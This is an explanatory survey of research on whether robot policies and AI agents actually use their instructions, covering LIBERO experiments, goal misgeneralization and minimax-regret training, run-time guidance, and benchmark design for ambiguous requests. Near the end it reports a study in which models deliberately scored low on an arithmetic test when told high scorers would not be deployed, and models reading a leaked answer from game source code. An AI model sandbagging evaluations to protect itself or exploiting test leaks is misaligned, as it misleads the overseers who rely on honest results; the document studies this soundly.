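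The robot that trained on 16 new tasks did badly even on those 16, despite having about 150 demonstrations of each. Hou and Zhao's conclusion that results like this show a fundamental limitation of VLAs seems too strong, because the original π₀.₅ scored 97% in their own tests of the Goal suite, where it has to choose among ten tasks at one table. The retrained robot's failure on tasks it had practised may instead be due to poor training, and the success rates don't show whether it went for the wrong object or dropped the right one. On all 59 new tasks, the robots that also trained on the official data scored 22.8% and 20.4%, close to the original's 21.4%, and they got worse at the official tasks.

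A smaller experiment on a real robot arm gives better evidence that training on other tasks in the same scene helps. Fang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ on 20 demonstrations of a scene's main task and varied the number of demonstrations of each alternative task. They ran ten trials of each of four alternatives: picking up the left or the right cup instead of the middle one, and putting a cup on a plate or in a basket instead of stacking it.

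| Demonstrations of each alternative | Left cup | Right cup | Plate | Basket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 40 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 22 of 40 |

Extra demonstrations also teach the movement, so a higher total does not by itself show that the robot followed the instruction. But the plate and the basket were alternative destinations for the same cup in the same scene, and after two demonstrations the robot succeeded in eight of ten trials with each. A robot that ignored the instruction would average at most ten successes in those 20 trials, and would reach 16 by luck less than one time in a hundred. So a few demonstrations of other tasks can be enough to make a robot's choice of destination depend on the instruction, even when the main task has ten times as many demonstrations.

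### A visual cue that the robot did not learn

If adding tasks to a scene makes a robot use its instructions, making the instructions redundant should make it stop using them. Xie and Alanwar tested this by changing the Goal suite so that the picture identified the task.

They trained two copies of OpenVLA on the suite's demonstrations, using the OpenVLA-OFT method. One copy saw the ordinary images. For the other, they painted a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The squares reduced the uncertainty about the instruction, given the scene, from 3.32 bits to zero, which is its value in a suite with one task per scene.

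The robot still used its instructions. When the square indicated one task and the instruction asked for another, it did what the instruction asked in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for the copy that had never seen a square. Removing the square or changing its colour made a difference of at most five percentage points. The robot had apparently not learned what the colours meant, since when the instruction was unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square in only 7–8% of runs, while the other copy did the scene's designated task in 3–6%.

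Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that when two inputs are each sufficient, the network learns to use the one that fits the data first. OpenVLA had learned to connect instructions with actions before this training began. Once the instruction accounted for the demonstrated movements, learning to use the square could reduce the error only a little further. In the Object suite, they suggest, the network learns to use the layout of the table first because its image-processing part already represents it. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers, unlike children who cannot yet read, are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in green.

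This fits the mathematics of learning from demonstrations, in which one-task scenes allow but do not force a robot to ignore its instructions. But the experiment does not show that such scenes are harmless. The square covered less than 2% of one camera's image and was a new, arbitrary code, whereas the robot's movement depends on the objects on a table. Training was also fairly short, at about 15,000 steps, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. A larger cue or longer training might have given a different result. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that their attempt to establish causation failed because the robot never learned the cue. Their case therefore rests on comparisons between suites and between models.

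A more informative version would keep a natural scene and vary how many of its tasks the robot is trained on, with the same amount of training per task. No robot study seems to have done this with enough trials to give a clear answer.

### How rare the separating levels can be

Games make this kind of experiment much easier because a program can generate as many levels as needed. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute, or proxy, goal call for different behaviour. Their agents received no instructions. They studied the same problem as in CoinRun, where the agent ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin.

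They used three kinds of maze:

- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse should find a piece of cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The proxy is going to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is going to the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse should open chests, which requires keys. Keys are usually scarce, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake does fairly well until there are more keys than chests.

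Let α be the share of training levels that separate the two goals. Suppose every level is worth at most one point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of them, so α = 0.01. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training never finds the best possible policy exactly, and if it stops within ε points of the best, it may well stop at this mouse whenever

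α ≤ ε.

The usual method, domain randomisation, is open to this problem because it draws training levels at a fixed rate. The alternative is to choose levels according to the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here θ is the level, V is the expected score, π is the agent's policy and the maximum is over all policies π′. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret in an ordinary level, but its regret can be almost a full point when the cheese is away from the corner, however rare such levels are. Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest, so an opponent that picks the levels will keep moving the cheese until the mouse goes after it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best possible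 on any mixture of the available levels.

Real training only approximates such an opponent. One method, PLR, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, does the same and also makes altered copies of those levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible score in a level, and they use the highest score the agent has achieved there. The researchers also tried the exact value, which they could calculate for these mazes.

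With domain randomisation, the agent pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless separating levels made up at least about 10% of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. Both regret-based methods succeeded with 1% in Cheese in the Corner, and some versions needed less. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

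That last figure depends on information that a designer would rarely have. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. An agent seldom gets a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the score achievable there and did not identify the levels most needed for training.

The methods also need a source of separating levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move the walls or the mouse's starting point but never the cheese, so it could multiply existing separating levels but not create the first one. When it could also move the cheese, it succeeded even with no separating levels in the original training set. Longer training only partly made up for a shortage of separating levels. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomisation eventually coped with a 0.1% share of them, but at lower shares it still did worse after 1.5 billion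 steps than most regret-based versions did after 200 million.

These results are the strongest evidence in this area that the training situations cause the failure, because the researchers changed only the share of separating levels. It would be a mistake to apply the percentages to robots. The game's score shows when the mouse has gone to the wrong place, but a robot that learns from demonstrations gets no such correction. It only sees what people did, so if nobody ever asked for the milk, it has no example of fetching it. For robots too, a few situations that separate two goals can probably be enough if training uses them often, but not if they are a negligible part of the average.

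### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Collecting new demonstrations is expensive, so some researchers have tried to get more use out of the instructions already in the data. The method in *LangForce* by Lian and colleagues rewards a robot for actions from which one could work out what it had been told to do. The reward is a log-likelihood ratio,

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

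This score is the logarithm of the factor by which the instruction multiplies an action's probability in Bayes' rule. At the Goal table, turning the stove's knob scores 3.32 bits, while lifting the arm slightly scores zero because it could be the start of any of the tasks.

Estimating the ratio requires a prediction with the instruction and one without it. Lian and colleagues get both from the same network by changing the order of its inputs, since each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier positions. They add 64 learned placeholders, called latent action queries, and the part of the network that produces movements receives only their contents.

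In one branch, the order is image, queries, instruction, so the queries contain information only from the image. In the other, the order is image, instruction, queries, so they can contain both. Training minimises

(1 − λ) L_post + λ L_prior − β L_LLR,

where L_post and L_prior are the errors in predicting the demonstrated movements with and without the instruction, and L_LLR is the estimated ratio. The weights are λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. When the robot is working, it uses only the branch that includes the instruction, so the method adds no delay.

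This may not work as the formula suggests. In a scene with only one task, the instruction is already certain, so the ratio is zero for every action the demonstrators take. The objective therefore has nothing to increase in exactly the scenes where a robot can ignore its instructions. It could help only where the instruction is still uncertain, or indirectly, by changing what the network learns from other scenes.

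The other reason is how Lian and colleagues estimate the ratio. They take the probability of the instruction from the branch whose queries have access only to the image, so those queries add no information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. Training also treats the subtracted term, log p(ℓ | v), as a constant. The result is close to training the network to predict the instruction from the image, which Lian and colleagues themselves say can strengthen the vision shortcut.

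However, the robot's average success rate over 480 trials in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The table shows how much of this improvement remained with parts of the method left out.

| Version | Success in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 55.2% |
| Ordinary network, also trained to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| With the queries but only one branch | 57.5% |
| With both branches but no ratio | 61.3% |
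| Full method | 66.5% |

More than half of the gain occurred without the ratio. Doubling the ratio's weight gave 65.5%, and tripling it gave 61.6%, about the same as leaving the ratio out.

SimplerEnv cannot show whether the gain came from better instruction following. It has four tasks, each with its own scene and a single goal, so a robot that had learned the four movements could score 100% without instructions. The network trained without instructions failed these tasks almost completely, so the words evidently helped the ordinary robot in some way. But the further 11-point gain could come from better grasping. The largest improvement, from 54.2% to 79.2%, was in putting an eggplant in a basket, which is the only task in that scene. A simple check would be to ask the robot to put the yellow cube on the green one, the reverse of the usual task.

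The results in the RoboCasa kitchens have the same problem. The new method raised the average score from 47.8% to 52.6%. One of the largest gains, from 46% to 72%, was in putting a bottle in a cabinet, a task on which the robot that never received instructions had scored 70%. In LIBERO's Goal suite, where the instruction matters, the score rose from 97.4% to 99.4%, but the ordinary robot was already using its instructions there and had little room to improve.

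The most relevant test used a real arm and four vegetables, with 100 demonstrations for each vegetable in the same scene. The new method succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary network in 71. If all four vegetables were within reach, a robot that ignored the instruction would have averaged at most 30 successes, so both methods were probably using it. The new method may have chosen the right vegetable more often, grasped better or both, but Lian and colleagues report only whether each trial succeeded. They describe collecting more ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution, and their method as a way to make better use of existing data.

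### Exaggerating the instruction's effect at run time

Fang and colleagues leave the trained robot as it is and change only how it computes its movements. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, makes one prediction with the instruction, a_cond, and one without it, a_uncond. It then enlarges the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond).

With ω = 0, the robot ignores the instruction, and with ω = 1 it behaves as usual. Suppose the soup it normally picks up is on its left and the milk is on its right. Without an instruction, the hand would move 4 cm to the left. The request for milk changes this to 1 cm to the left, which is a shift in the correct direction but not a large enough one. With ω = 1.5, the setting used for π₀.₅, the movement becomes

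−4 + 1.5 × (−1 − (−4)) = 0.5,

or half a centimetre to the right. If the request had made no difference, both predictions would be −4 and no value of ω would help. The method also enlarges any error in the difference between the predictions, and Fang and colleagues found that a high ω made the robot's movements less accurate.

The prediction without an instruction can come from the same model given a blank instruction or from a second network trained on images alone. The table gives the results for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-CF.

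| Guidance | Touched the requested object | Finished the requested task | Finished the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Blank instruction | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate network | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

The separate network gave better results than the blank instruction, perhaps because a blank instruction can disrupt a model's movements as well as remove information. With either method, π₀.₅ still finished the usual task more often than the requested one. The guidance reduced the usual task more than it increased the requested one. With a blank instruction, the usual task became 17.4 points less common and the requested task only 3.6 points more common. For OpenVLA-OFT with a separate network, the usual task fell from 78.6% to 41.0%, while the requested one rose from 0.4% to 2.1%. Reducing the usual task is an improvement if that task is harmful, even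 when the robot still fails to do the requested one.

On the real arm, guidance with a separate network raised success by 17.2 points on average. In the experiment with extra demonstrations, it raised successes from 3 to 8 out of 40 with no demonstrations of the alternatives, from 8 to 20 with one of each, and from 22 to 30 with two. Without demonstrations of the alternatives, all five additional successes were with the plate, and the other three tasks stayed at zero. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' warning that guidance cannot supply a skill the robot lacks. Guidance makes each computation take about 1.6 times as long, and the second network nearly doubles memory use.

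Image generators often use a similar technique, and their developers usually prepare for it by blanking some of the descriptions during training. When Fang and colleagues did this with π₀.₅, the robot followed instructions less often. Even with guidance, it finished the requested task in only 3.7% of runs in LIBERO-CF's Spatial scenes, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary model without guidance, and it did the usual task in 86.5%, up from 56.9%. In a scene with one task, every demonstration with a blanked instruction trains the robot to do that task without being asked. Other differences between the two training runs may have contributed, but this result is what one would expect if a robot learns to neglect its instructions by succeeding without them.

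## How to build tests in which only the instruction settles the goal

To see whether an agent follows instructions, a tester needs scenes that allow several goals and a record of which goal the agent pursued in each run. Existing benchmarks can often supply the scenes, as LangGap's extra tasks for LIBERO show.

### The procedure

The same steps work for robots, games and software agents.

1. Choose scenes with k goals that the agent can reach and that exclude one another, so that no run can achieve two of them.
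2. Ask for each goal equally often, and give the agent equal practice at each.
3. Pair every scene with every instruction, starting from the same saved state each time.
4. Check that each goal is reachable, first with a person or a scripted controller, and then with the agent itself after removing the alternatives from the scene.
5. Publish the blind ceiling, which is 1/k under these conditions, and the score the agent actually gets without its instruction.
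6. For each run, record whether the agent achieved the requested goal, its default goal, another listed goal or none.

RoboFollow, by Guo and colleagues, largely follows this design. Four of its six scenes have 16 tasks each, with 50 demonstrations per task, and the test tasks require only movements that the robot has practised. In one scene, the robot must pick up a block that the instruction identifies by its position next to another object. The blind ceiling there is 1/16, or 6.25%. π₀.₅ completed 98.8% of the practised tasks with normal instructions and 6.3% with empty ones, which matches the ceiling.

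In another scene, the robot must move a slab along a particular route. The ceiling is again 6.25%, but π₀.₅ scored 0.0% with empty instructions. The empty input may have disrupted the robot's movements, or the robot may have moved a slab in a way that matched none of the tasks. A benchmark should publish both figures because the ceiling is a property of the scene, while the measured score also depends on the agent tested.

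The choice of scenes can also affect whether a fix appears to work. Exaggerating the instruction's effect at run time made π₀.₅ follow more instructions in LIBERO-CF, where each scene has one practised task. Guo and colleagues tried a similar method at the same strength on a scene with 16 practised tasks, and task completion fell from 89.4% to 25.0%. They suggest that the model's prediction without an instruction is a stable baseline when there is one obvious task, but that with 16 it is little more than a guess and the method mostly amplifies noise.

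### A worked example

Suppose a robot has one mug and four places to put it: a tray, a hook, a shelf and a box. The mug can end up in only one place, so if the success check uses its final position, each episode can meet at most one of the four goals. The tester gives each instruction 50 times, for a total of 200 episodes. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Take a mixed agent that lets the instruction decide in half of its runs and goes for the tray in the other half. Whatever it attempts, it succeeds 80% of the time. On average, its results would look like this:

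| Instruction | Tray | Hook | Shelf | Box | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the mug on the tray" | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "Put the mug on the hook" | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "Put the mug on the shelf" | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| "Put the mug in the box" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

A blind agent with the same skill and the same preference would have four identical rows, each with 40 runs under "Tray" and 10 under "No goal". A perfect follower with 80% motor skill would have 40 runs in each diagonal cell and 10 under "No goal" in each row.

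The instruction effect for a goal g is the chance that the agent does g when told to, minus the chance that it does g when told to do something else:

E_g = P(does g | told g) − P(does g | told another goal).

For the mixed agent and the hook, this difference is 20/50 − 0/150 = 0.40. For the tray, it is 40/50 − 60/150 = 0.40. The agent follows the tray instruction twice as often as any other, but it also puts the mug on the tray in 40% of the runs in which it isn't told to. The subtraction removes this preference.

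The average effect over all the goals has a simple form. If S is the share of runs that achieve the requested goal and W is the share that achieve a different listed goal, then

E = S − W / (k − 1).

Each run therefore scores 1 if the agent did what it was told, −1/3 if it did one of the other three things, and 0 if it did none of the four. The standard error over 200 runs is √(v/200), where v is the variance of these scores within each instruction, averaged over the four instructions. For the mixed agent, the variance is 0.16 for the tray instruction and 0.373 for each of the others, so v is 0.32. The standard error is then 0.04, and the 95% margin is about ±0.08.

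The last row of the next table adds a clumsy follower, which always attempts the right goal but succeeds only 40% of the time.

| Agent | Requested goal | Another listed goal | No goal | Instruction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.00 ± 0.03 |
| Perfect follower, 80% skill | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 ± 0.06 |
| Mixed | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.40 ± 0.08 |
| Clumsy follower | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.40 ± 0.07 |

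The mixed agent has a higher success rate than the clumsy follower and the same instruction effect, but in 30% of runs it puts the mug somewhere its owner did not ask for, which the clumsy follower never does. No single number shows this difference, so the tester has to publish the outcomes as well as the effect. If an agent is equally skilled at every goal, the effect equals its skill multiplied by the share of runs in which the instruction decides the goal. So dividing the effect by the share of runs that achieve any goal gives the share in which the instruction decides, which is 0.40/0.80, or half, for the mixed agent and 0.40/0.40, or all, for the clumsy follower.

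Two hundred runs are enough to tell these agents apart overall, but not to measure performance on each goal precisely. The margin for the hook alone is about 0.14. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, which is optimistic if many of them share a starting position. Guo and colleagues give a similar warning about a small trial on a real arm, in which π₀.₅ succeeded in 20 of 40 runs with practised instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The 95% intervals are 35–65% and 7–29%, but they don't account for differences between instructions or between separately trained copies of the model.

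### Agents that do everything

In a world with few goals, an agent can pass without reading its instruction by doing everything it knows how to do. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) adapts Crafter, a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, eating a cow and making a stone pickaxe, and normally rewards the player once for each. The adapted version rewards the agent only for completing its instruction, a list of up to five goals. Grigsby and colleagues worried that the agent might ignore the list and cycle through all its skills.

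For comparison, they also trained an agent on the normal reward, without instructions. Averaged over 15 of the achievements, this agent performed each one in 90% of episodes, while the agent with instructions performed them in 96% of episodes when asked. So if an agent is scored only on whether it made a stone pickaxe at some point in the episode, a high score is almost no evidence that it was following an instruction.

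Grigsby and colleagues added goals such as travelling to a particular point on the map, with so many possible points that an agent could hardly visit them all. They also tried instructions unrelated to normal progress in the game, such as placing a stone near one corner and another near the opposite corner. The agent often failed at this because long journeys attract enemies, but the researchers observed that it didn't waste time on unrelated goals, which is good evidence that it was using its instructions. However, an agent that does everything would still pass the pickaxe check.

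A stricter success check addresses the problem directly. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses over 900 instructions for a similar environment. A run passes only if the agent achieves exactly the goals it was given, triggers no extra achievements and then signals that it has finished. An agent that cycles through its skills fails because it triggers extra achievements, and one that never read the instruction doesn't know when to stop. The check presumably has to allow for necessary steps, such as collecting stone before making a furnace. The paper's agents succeeded at 34–44% of single goals and 21% of combinations, but these rates don't show how many of the failures came from extra achievements.

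It is often simpler to record the first goal the agent completes, as Xie and Alanwar did with LIBERO. An agent that works through k goals in a fixed order then scores 1/k. This method works for the mug, but not when one goal is a step towards another.

Extra actions matter even when they don't help the agent pass. RoboFollow reserves 20% of its main scores for stopping, so a robot that does the right task and then starts another can lose up to that much. In software, a tester can compare the whole final state with the state the request should have produced and list every difference. This would reveal extra work such as the hidden file in the Task Alignment Benchmark.

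### Preferred objects, telltale wording and new skills

In the mug example, the blind agent would score 80%, the same as the perfect follower, if the tester only asked for the tray, and zero if the tester only asked for the hook. No single goal is neutral, so the tester has to ask for each one in turn, as ManipScope does. An agent may also prefer a position. If four objects stand in four positions, the tester can use four arrangements in which each object occupies each position once, which shows whether the agent prefers the red block or whatever is on the left.

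A test is flawed if the wording of its instructions correlates with the layout of its scenes. If a benchmark's writers compose each instruction while looking at a picture of the scene, they may write "grab" when the object is near and "fetch" when it is far away. Pairing every scene with every instruction removes this correlation. To check, a tester can train a simple classifier to guess the instruction from the starting image. The classifier should be right about 1/k of the time on scenes it was not trained on.

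A subtler version of the problem appears in RoboFollow's own training instructions. In the scene with the blocks, the robot learns to pick up the block "to the right of the red ball", "to the left of the green ball" or "in front of the red cylinder". Whenever a landmark identifies the block to pick up, it appears with the same relation. The robot needs the instruction to know which block to take, but it can ignore the relation and learn that "green ball" means a certain spot on the table.

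Guo and colleagues test for this by moving the landmarks while keeping the instruction. In the practised layout, π₀ chose correctly at nearly every stage, with an intent score of 98.2%. After the landmarks moved, its score fell to 0.0%, and π₀.₅'s fell from 99.1% to 45.5%. An agent can therefore show a high instruction effect in familiar scenes by using sentences as labels. To find out whether it understands the sentences, testers have to recombine their parts.

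If a new combination also demands a new movement, the robot may fail because it can't make the movement. RoboFollow avoids this by keeping the target and changing how the instruction describes it. In one scene, the robot has practised picking up the small red cube as "the rightmost cube", and the test calls it "the red cube". The robot knows both words and the movement, so if it goes elsewhere, inability is an unlikely explanation. On such tests in that scene, π₀.₅'s intent score fell from 100% to 32.4%. The results on the real arm are harder to interpret because the new instructions were not matched to the practised ones in difficulty.

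### LIBERO-X

A benchmark can lower its blind ceiling by including more tasks per scene. *LIBERO-X*, released by Wang, Zhang and colleagues in January 2026, has 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 simulated scenes, an average of six tasks per scene. The paper gives LIBERO's average as 2.6, apparently counting all 130 of its tasks, since the 40 tasks researchers normally use for testing average only 1.3 per scene. If the tasks in each LIBERO-X scene excluded one another, the blind ceiling would be 100/600, or 17%, compared with 75% for LIBERO's four suites.

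But some of the tasks overlap. For one kitchen scene, Wang and colleagues list four:

- Close the bottom drawer.
- Close the bottom drawer and put the yellow bowl on the plate.
- Close the bottom drawer and put the green bowl on the plate.
- Put the green bowl in the bottom drawer and close it.

If the checks ignore extra actions, as LIBERO's do, a robot that always did the second task would also pass the first. It would score 50% without an instruction. A robot that put the green bowl in the drawer, closed the drawer and put the yellow bowl on the plate could pass three of the four tasks.

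The time limit makes such strategies harder, because a robot gets only 1.1 times as long as people needed on average for the same task. Wang and colleagues found that success rates rose as they relaxed the limit, and levelled off beyond about 1.3 times the human average. They avoided limits of 1.5 times or more so that robots could not succeed by brute-force trial and error. Closing a drawer takes people little time, so a robot that starts with the bowls may well fail that task.

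The benchmark has five levels of difficulty, each of which adds a change to the ones before it.

| Level | Added change | π₀.₅ | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% | 29.6% |
| 3 | Objects swapped or added | 36.0% | 17.0% |
| 4 | New colours, sizes and objects | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% | 8.2% |

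π₀.₅'s 65.2% at the first level is hard to explain unless it was using its instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, π₀ and X-VLA scored around 30%, which a blind robot might reach if enough tasks overlap. They also had only about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO, so they may have followed their instructions but lacked practice.

Because the changes accumulate, a failure at level 5 could come from any of them. The rewording lowered the average by only about three points, but it is a weak test of instruction following because a robot that ignores its instruction would lose none. Wang and colleagues could learn more from their existing scenes by giving the robot each of a scene's six instructions from the same starting state and applying all six success checks to every run.

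### Requests that leave things out

In the mug example, the instruction contains everything the robot needs to know, but real requests often leave things out. Someone who says "put the shopping away" expects the ice cream to go in the freezer. One could object that scenes with four equally likely goals are unrealistic, because the surroundings usually make some readings of a request more likely than others. One could also object that these scenes penalise the sensible inference people want from an assistant. Developers who train for such tests might end up with assistants that need everything spelled out.

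Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, show how much an agent can miss by following only the literal words of a request. They tested 16 language models on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud. The sound is in stereo and its balance is far to the right, so besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch to mono and centre the balance. It also has to resume the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can discover all of it by looking at the settings.

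Other requests involve privacy or irreversible mistakes, such as deleting old documents that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. That rate doesn't carry over to ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Newer models may also do better. But the scenarios still support the objection, since an agent that did exactly what the user said and nothing else would fail them.

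People infer a goal from both the words and the scene. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed 120 people animations of a person and a robot working together in a maze with four coloured gems, and asked them to judge which gem the pair wanted. Half of the viewers also saw what the person had told the robot at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The table gives the average probability that viewers assigned to the right gem.

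| Point in the animation | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 51% | 23% |
| Middle | 56% | 44% |
| End | 94% | 92% |

Without the instruction, viewers began at about chance. With it, they began at only 51%, because they still had to infer the gem from a request for help with a door or a key. In the example with the blue door, they gave less weight to the green gem, which the person could reach alone, and to the red gem, which was closer to a different door, leaving two likely gems. By the end, the pair's movements had revealed the gem and the instruction made almost no difference, but a helper who waited that long would have been of little use.

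Ying and colleagues model this with Bayes' rule. For a goal g, an instruction u and the actions a seen so far,

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) × P(u | plan for g) × P(a | plan for g).

The first factor is how likely the goal was beforehand, and the other two are how likely the words and the actions would each be if the pair were pursuing that goal.

The formula answers part of the objection. When a scene favours no goal, P(g) is the same for all of them, so an agent that infers well will follow a clear instruction and lose nothing by being good at inference. A clear instruction should usually outweigh the scene even when the scene suggests a different goal. Suppose a full laundry basket beside an empty washing machine makes it 95% likely that the owner wants the machine loaded and 5% likely that they want the basket upstairs. If people who want the basket upstairs are 1,000 times as likely to say "take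 the basket upstairs" as people who want the machine loaded, the odds after hearing it are (5/95) × 1,000, or about 53 to 1 in favour of upstairs.

Scenes with many likely goals can be realistic. A toolbox, a fridge full of drinks or an online shop reveals little about what someone will ask for. But a benchmark made up only of such scenes would not reward an agent for noticing the ice cream or show what happens when the scene and the instruction conflict.

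### A mixed design

A better benchmark would include scenes where the agent should use context to fill in what the request leaves out, scenes where it should follow the request even though the context suggests something else, and scenes where it should ask. A single setting can often provide all three, such as a kitchen counter with a dirty blue mug and a clean red one.

| Request | What the agent should do |
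|---|---|
| "Wash the mug" | Wash the blue mug, because it is dirty |
| "Wash the red mug" | Wash the red mug, although it is clean |
| "Bring me my mug" | Ask which one it is, if nothing shows whose it is |

An agent that always washes the dirty mug passes only the first, and one that always asks passes only the last. The tester should also swap the mugs, so that the red one is dirty and the blue one clean. The tester can then measure the effect of context in the same way as the effect of an instruction, by taking the chance that the agent washes the red mug when it is dirty and subtracting the chance when it is clean. The difference should be large for "wash the mug" and zero for "wash the red mug".

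Someone has to decide which requests belong in which group. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two experts review each scenario and kept it only if everyone agreed. The tester could get more detail with a method like that of Ying and colleagues, by showing people the scene and the request and asking how likely they think each goal is. The agent should act if nearly everyone settles on one goal, and ask or find out more if they are split between two, as viewers of the blue door were.

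### Scoring questions

When a request is unclear enough that the agent should ask a question, checking only the final result is not enough, because the agent may guess right. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reports on 78 successful runs by four agents on web tasks with unclear requests. In 69 of them, the agent made its choice while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices. The agent received a clarifying answer before choosing in only three. The check needs to record whether the agent asked before it acted, and the tester should randomise the intended answer so that no guess succeeds more often than chance.

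Counting an agent's questions can also mislead. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users often left requirements unsaid on tasks that involved finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases on those tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said. The agents did adjust to users' preferences on tasks that involved taking an action, where they asked a question in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first and 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

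A benchmark should therefore measure both missed and needless questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) sorts details into those a phone agent can learn from the user's history and those only the user can supply. Agents asked for at most 44.3% of the details they could get only by asking, and 23% to 40% of their questions were unnecessary. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises both kinds of error. Including complete requests lets a benchmark detect needless questions. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask, found that methods with similar rates of asking about vague requests could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed.

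*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that getting answers to their questions would raise agents' success by about 8 percentage points when a request leaves its context unclear, but would do little to stop them from violating constraints. The tester should record whether the agent asked separately from what it did with the answer.

### Ruling out confusion

An agent that seems to disregard its principal may have misunderstood what the principal wanted. In 2026, Gerson and Aditya published advice on designing environments for studying a model's motives, based on more than 20 they had built. They recommend situations with uncertain causes and surprising outcomes, which suit an investigation better than a benchmark. Their other three principles apply directly here: the user's intent should be clear, the environment should not nudge the model towards the behaviour under study, and the situation should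 be realistic.

One of Gerson and Aditya's cases shows why clear intent matters. They told a model that it was taking a test before deployment, and a file in its environment said that models scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, although it could do the arithmetic. This looked like self-protection, but R1's written reasoning often quoted a sentence saying that the testers wanted to determine whether it could be deployed, and concluded that they wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya changed the prompt and the file to make the testers' intent clearer, the rate of low scores fell to 4.2%. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero.

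They conclude that confusion fully explained the low scores. That may be right, but their changes did more than clarify the request. One version marked the passage about consequences as something to ignore, and the other moved it to a list of past changes. The models may have scored higher partly because they attended less to the consequences. A cleaner experiment would leave the passage where it was and add one sentence stating that the user wants the model to answer as many questions correctly as it can.

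The advice against nudges needs adapting for scenes in which the instruction should override context, because there the tester wants to study the nudge's effect. The laundry basket has to stand beside the empty machine, but the tester can also run the same instruction with the basket somewhere neutral, such as the hallway. If the robot takes the basket upstairs from the hallway but loads the machine when the basket is beside it, the robot has followed the scene instead of the instruction.

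Realism also affects how an agent reads a request. In one of Gerson and Aditya's environments, the source code of a number-guessing game showed where the answer was, and some models read the answer. A model might reasonably take such an obvious leak for part of the puzzle. Similarly, an agent that finds four identical mugs beside four labelled targets may realise it is being tested and read its instruction more carefully than it would in a kitchen. Gerson and Aditya suggest asking whether a reasonable person would say that the situation could really happen. A cluttered counter meets that standard and can still offer four possible goals.
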